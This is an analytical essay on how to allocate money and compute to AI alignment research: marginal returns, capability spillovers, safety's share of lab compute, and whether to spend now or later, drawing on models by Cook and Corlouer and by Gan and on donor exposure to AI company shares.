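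Suppose a donor with $10 million is choosing between AI alignment and preventing engineered pandemics, and a disaster of either kind would kill everyone. Alignment has a budget of $1 billion and an η of 0.05, and the risk of an AI disaster is 10 percent. Pandemic prevention has a budget of $200 million and an η of 0.25, and the risk of an engineered pandemic is 1 percent. The grant would lower the AI risk by 0.005 percentage points or the pandemic risk by 0.012, so the donor should fund pandemic prevention even though the pandemic risk is only a tenth as large. If η for alignment were also 0.25, the grant would lower the AI risk by 0.025 points, and alignment would be the better choice.

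The value of a life doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same on both sides. A donor choosing among ways to prevent catastrophes therefore needs good estimates of marginal returns, and the arguments that persuade a government to act are of little help.

The stakes do matter when the alternative is ordinary charity. If a health charity saves a life for $5,000, $10 million saves 2,000 people. At an η of 0.05, the alignment grant saves 400,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, and it would match the charity at an η of 0.00025. But the charity can count the deaths it prevents, while the alignment figure is based on an invented curve. A donor could reasonably doubt that a particular grant has any effect, especially if it would mostly raise salaries or replace someone else's money.

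### Spending that does harm

All these curves assume that more spending never increases the risk, but many people in the field disagree. In the comments on a summary of Jones's paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one reader asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar and observed that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse others with the same aim of making it worse.

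A simple way to include capability spillovers is to give them their own elasticity, κ (kappa), so that the risk is proportional to B^(κ − η). If η is 0.05 and κ is 0.02, doubling the budget in the example lowers the risk from 10 to 9.8 percent, at $4.9 billion per percentage point. If κ is 0.07, doubling the budget raises the risk to 10.1 percent. When safety research is more productive, with an η of 0.25, doubling the budget lowers the risk to 8.8 percent even if κ is 0.07. The high stakes that seemed to justify almost any spending don't justify it when κ exceeds η, because they also multiply the harm from the added risk.

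To account for false confidence, a model needs a curve for risk and a second equation for how developers respond to what they believe about that risk. Suppose a lab has a 60 percent chance of releasing a system, and the system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, so the overall risk is 6 percent. Research then cuts the chance of catastrophe after release to 8 percent, but tests make it look like 4 percent. If the lab becomes 80 percent likely to release the system as a result, the overall risk rises to 6.4 percent, even though the system is safer. The second equation is also needed for the opposite effect, since better tests could lead the lab to hold back a dangerous system that it would otherwise have released.

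### Should a third of research budgets go to safety?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They set this share without estimating the risk or the returns, and it isn't the solution to any of the equations above. A share is easy to state, though, and lets safety funding grow along with AI research.

We can still work out what would have to be true for a third to be the right share. Suppose the value of research is proportional to C^a × S^b, where C is spending on capability research and S is spending on safety research. The best share for safety is then b/(a + b). A third is right if a 1 percent increase in safety spending adds half as much value as a 1 percent increase in capability spending. For Anthropic's reported 6 percent of research compute to be right, the increase in safety spending would have to add only about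 a sixteenth as much.

A lab would probably spend too small a share on alignment even if it estimated the returns correctly, because it earns much of the profit from a better model but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. This is a good argument for a minimum, but it doesn't show that the minimum should be a third.

The benefit of a higher share could be modest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of limits on AI development, assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Quadrupling that share therefore makes safety learning only 1.5 times as fast. By the same formula, going from 6 percent of research compute to a third would make it 1.7 times as fast. The change would also leave capability research with 29 percent less compute, and some of the gain in safety might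 come from that reduction.

Other proposals are much stricter. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives an example in which a lab uses at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, so safety would get at least five-sixths of all research compute.

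A lab could also reach a third while spending very little on alignment, by funding work on ethical use or relabelling existing projects. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, might pay for safety research. An independent body could then choose the projects and adjust spending as it learned what the money achieved, whereas a lab spending a fixed share has no reason to find out.

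## Should money and compute be spent now or later?

A budget for alignment research also needs a timetable. Some research can't be hurried, which is a reason to start early. But AI models are improving so fast that other work may be much cheaper, or more useful, in a few years.

### Time as an input

Suppose a result depends on four experiments that take three months each, and the design of each one depends on what the previous one found. Four teams would need a year to get the result, the same as one team, because the experiments can't be run in parallel.

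Even when people can divide the work, crash programmes are expensive. If λ, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to researchers, is 0.5, then 100 researchers working for four years produce twice as many new ideas as 400 researchers working for one, though both programmes use 400 researcher-years. A funder would need 1,600 researchers to match the slower programme in a single year.

Training takes time too. If the number of experienced supervisors can grow by at most 50 percent a year, going from 100 to 500 takes about four years, however much funders spend. A funder who starts three years late can recover the lost time only by bringing in senior people from other fields.

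### The case for spending early

Coefficient Giving argues for spending early partly because organisations need time to expand. It is also preparing for an expected wave of donations from AI wealth, which will do more good if organisations able to use the money already exist. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, citing rapid technical progress, AI agents that write code, and the revenue growth of frontier labs.

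This argument is strongest for spending that builds on itself. If supervisors train enough people to increase their number by 50 percent a year, one extra supervisor today becomes 2.25 extra supervisors in two years. A donor who waited would have to earn 125 percent on their investments over those two years to do as well, assuming training costs stay the same and someone pays the extra salaries. The argument is weaker for a routine safety test, which a team could run just as well in two years.

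Short timelines also make waiting risky. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that research will stop being able to help, money saved for two years has a 36 percent chance of arriving too late. But Coefficient Giving has only one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates.

### The case for waiting

Later models may be better to study. They can make new experiments possible, as happened when models began to write out their reasoning. A problem that is vague today may also become obvious once a model displays it, and work on an older model may be irrelevant to its successors.

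Automated research may also become much cheaper. Suppose the cost of AI agents' work halves every year. A donor who waits two years can buy four times as much, and even with a 36 percent chance of being too late, the expected amount is 2.6 times what the money would buy today. For human researchers, the same calculation favors spending now if their pay is rising. A donor could therefore sensibly pay to train researchers now and save money for agents later.

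Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor, discusses spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would rapidly improve AI. One problem is that donors would compete with many others for the same chips and models. Labs might also keep their best models to themselves, leaving even well-funded donors with nothing to buy.

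Labs could also save their effort for later. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a backup plan in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. The leading labs that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over other labs allowed. They would start the pause at the last possible moment, so that AI systems close to superintelligence could do the alignment research.

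Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would prefer a global pause. The plan also depends on the labs having good alignment teams when the pause begins, so someone has to hire and train those people beforehand. Even a plan to use most of the compute late therefore needs early spending on people.

### A spending schedule from 2022

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to calculate how quickly donors should spend the money set aside for reducing AI risk. In the model, a single funder controls all of this money, starting with about $4 billion. Each year the funder can pay for research or influence over AI developers, or keep the money invested. Investments grow by 20 percent a year at first, and the growth rate falls towards 8.5 percent.

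Research and influence both raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, turns out well. As effort grows, that chance follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones little again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive and chooses the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success.

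Time matters because the model has steeply diminishing returns within each year. The amount of new research is proportional to:

(yearly spending)^0.3

Doubling a year's spending raises that year's research by only 23 percent, so spending $1 billion in one year buys a fifth as much research as spending $100 million a year for ten years. But the case for starting early is weakened because research loses about 3 percent of its value each year as it becomes outdated, and influence loses half its value in less than three years.

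The table shows roughly what share of the money the funder should spend each year up to 2030, depending on the median date for AGI.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Saving is best if the problem is hard and AGI is far off, because a little preparation barely helps and the money can grow until it pays for enough. If AGI is near, the money has no time to grow that much. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3 percent a year, so they concluded that spending should speed up. But the best schedule was usually only 5 to 15 percent better than spending just the investment income. When they drew nearly all the assumptions at random, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year.

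The model has about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. One reviewer found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake made the value of spending after a warning that AGI was imminent depend on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending, so this mistake didn't affect them.

The reviewer also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Real donors react to each other, so if one spends early, another may decide to save. Another commenter suspected that spending much faster would do harm, for example by giving the community a reputation for waste. The model can't represent this harm because it assumes an unlimited supply of worthwhile projects whose quality declines gradually.

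Cook and Corlouer's model also leaves out part of the case for early spending. They acknowledge that a field might get better returns if it grew slowly than if it grew suddenly, but in their model only the current year's spending matters. In the model, a funder who has spent nothing for five years can spend $500 million in the sixth as productively as one who has built up to that level.

### Gan's model of a lab

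Gan's model of how a frontier lab divides its compute also covers timing. The modeled period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI is better than top human experts at nearly all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab doubles its compute every six months and gives 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers.

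Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the monthly chance of losing control of AI, both for the current model and for every later one. The speed of learning, compared with its speed at a 5 percent safety share, is:

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / s₀)

Here s is safety's share of compute and s₀ is 5 percent. The first ½ is the learning that needs no dedicated compute, for example from watching deployed models. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and the elasticity at s₀ is 0.25.

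In Gan's model, if the lab gave all its compute to safety, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Halving the danger from a given AI model would take 2.9 months instead of about eight. Compute is a poor substitute for time here only because of the formula Gan assumed.

### Why safety should get its compute early

Gan compares ways of giving safety more compute. Each reduces the total value of the services customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5 percent. In each case in the table, the extra compute comes from customers, and capability research keeps its 50 percent.

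| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by month 15 | 51% |

Better timing alone lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, three quarters of which comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less when the lab takes compute from them early, because it has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

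This doesn't mean that the safety team should shrink, because the lab has eight times as much compute at the end as at the beginning, so 5 percent at the end is roughly as many chips as a third at the start. The argument is also about when to use compute within those 18 months, so it doesn't show that a donor should spend more in 2026 than in 2027.

The result could reverse if safety research became productive enough as models improved. In Gan's scenario, it would have to become more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. Anyone who wants to save most alignment research for the most advanced models is counting on such an increase. Nobody has measured how much more productive better models make safety research, but a threefold or larger increase doesn't seem far-fetched if the models do much of the research.

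However, waiting at the last moment is also dangerous. In the scenario, a lab that pauses with the first model faces about a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe a month, compared with over 40 percent in the first month if it pauses with the last model. These numbers are assumptions too, and anyone who expects the lab to keep its most advanced models under control would make the second number much lower and have less reason to hurry.

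### Should customers or capability research give up compute?

Moving compute from capability research to safety delays more powerful models. This gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives, but the world also spends longer exposed to the models that already exist. In the main scenario, moving a chip to safety from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than moving one from serving customers.

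Taking the extra safety compute from capability research may still be the worse choice, because it delays the end of the 18 months, when the lab no longer needs its capability research chips and can use them to serve customers. If customers can then use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, they lose a lot with each month of delay, and the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they can use less than that, some should come from capability research as well.

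The answer changes if safety needs much more compute. Once customers have given up services worth about 30 percent of the total, they value each further chip so highly that taking chips from capability research sacrifices less value, even if customers could use every chip that research would later free.

The answer also changes if capability research already uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should supply the extra compute at Anthropic. But the 73 percent includes compute for free users, so the research share could be below the threshold.

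The general reasoning is more useful here than the 63.5 percent threshold, which is extremely sensitive to how fast the value of extra customer service falls. The threshold drops to 43 percent if the value falls more slowly than Gan assumes, and rises to 240 percent if it falls faster. A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research should always contribute.

### Where the 51 percent comes from

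The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that strict safety rules could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the beginning and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to exactly 40 percent. Because the model assumes that safety research works well, its results can't be evidence for that.

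The result depends on how far the pause is assumed to lower the risk. If it lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best way of moving compute from customers would leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 51 percent. If it lowered the risk to 30 percent, the chance would be 43 percent. When the starting risk is 25 percent, the best schedule leaves 14 percent, because Gan assumes that research removes the same fraction of the danger at both starting levels.

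The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In one variant the danger continues, and keeping the shares constant leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

### When safety research may not work well

Gan also tested policies with constant shares when the lab doesn't know how productive safety research will be. In the ten cases where safety research didn't also advance capability, not knowing raised the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points at the same cost to customers. Knowing about capability spillovers in advance mattered much more. In the main version, it could lower the risk by up to 5.9 points, because a lab that knew about them could do more safety research.

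Uncertainty about productivity matters far more to a regulator who wants to make promises. The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a government that promises to keep the danger below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and not to delay any stage of AI development by more than 12 months.

Without safety research, just operating the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, with all compute going to safety, that takes 17 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If research is only half as productive, the work takes 34 months, and the government can't keep both promises. It can keep both only if productivity is at least 57 percent of the assumed value.

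One policy that keeps both promises is for the lab to devote all its compute to safety for a year, then follow its original development path exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety gets the rest. This works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Between 57 and 69 percent, the paper doesn't settle whether any policy would work.

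If research is as productive as assumed, a shorter version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of learning and costs customers 4.1 percent. Knowing this in advance would save them about two thirds of the cost. Even a funder who plans to spend most of its money later therefore has a good reason to spend some early on measuring what safety research achieves.

### Donors who own AI shares

Waiting is riskier for donors whose money is in AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely frontier labs are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied with Claude's estimate of 10 percent, and would have guessed higher if anything. Lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation are heavily exposed to AI, and Chen suspects that funders such as Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn are too.

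Expected donations depend heavily on share prices. Stan notes that Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year, which assumes a 10 percent payout, could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave their money away faster. If the shares fell by 80 percent, the same payout would produce only about $7 billion.

If each doubling of the field's budget helps alignment research equally, a fall that large would do more harm than a doubling would do good, because an 80 percent cut undoes 2.3 doublings. A small donor can't ignore this risk, because much of other donors' wealth depends on the same companies. The field already had one such shock when the exchange FTX failed. Cook and Corlouer had counted about $32 billion of wealth available to the wider effective altruism community, including $17 billion that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a figure they looked up weeks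 before the failure.

Another reply to Chen suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth much less after one. If AI progress had stalled, researchers would have more time. AI shares would pay out most when AI was advancing quickly and alignment research was most urgent, which is a reason to keep some.

But share prices could also fall while AI kept advancing. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Alignment research would be just as urgent, but many of its donors would have lost most of their money. Price competition between labs could have a similar effect.

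A donor can protect money held in AI shares without rushing out grants, by selling some of the shares and holding bonds until there is a good use for the money. Spending sooner makes more sense when an organisation is ready to grow, or when the donor can give the shares away but can't easily sell them. A three-year grant protects its recipient only if the donor pays it upfront or sets the money aside. If the donor plans to sell shares each year to pay the next instalment, a crash in the second year could leave the organisation with staff it can no longer pay.
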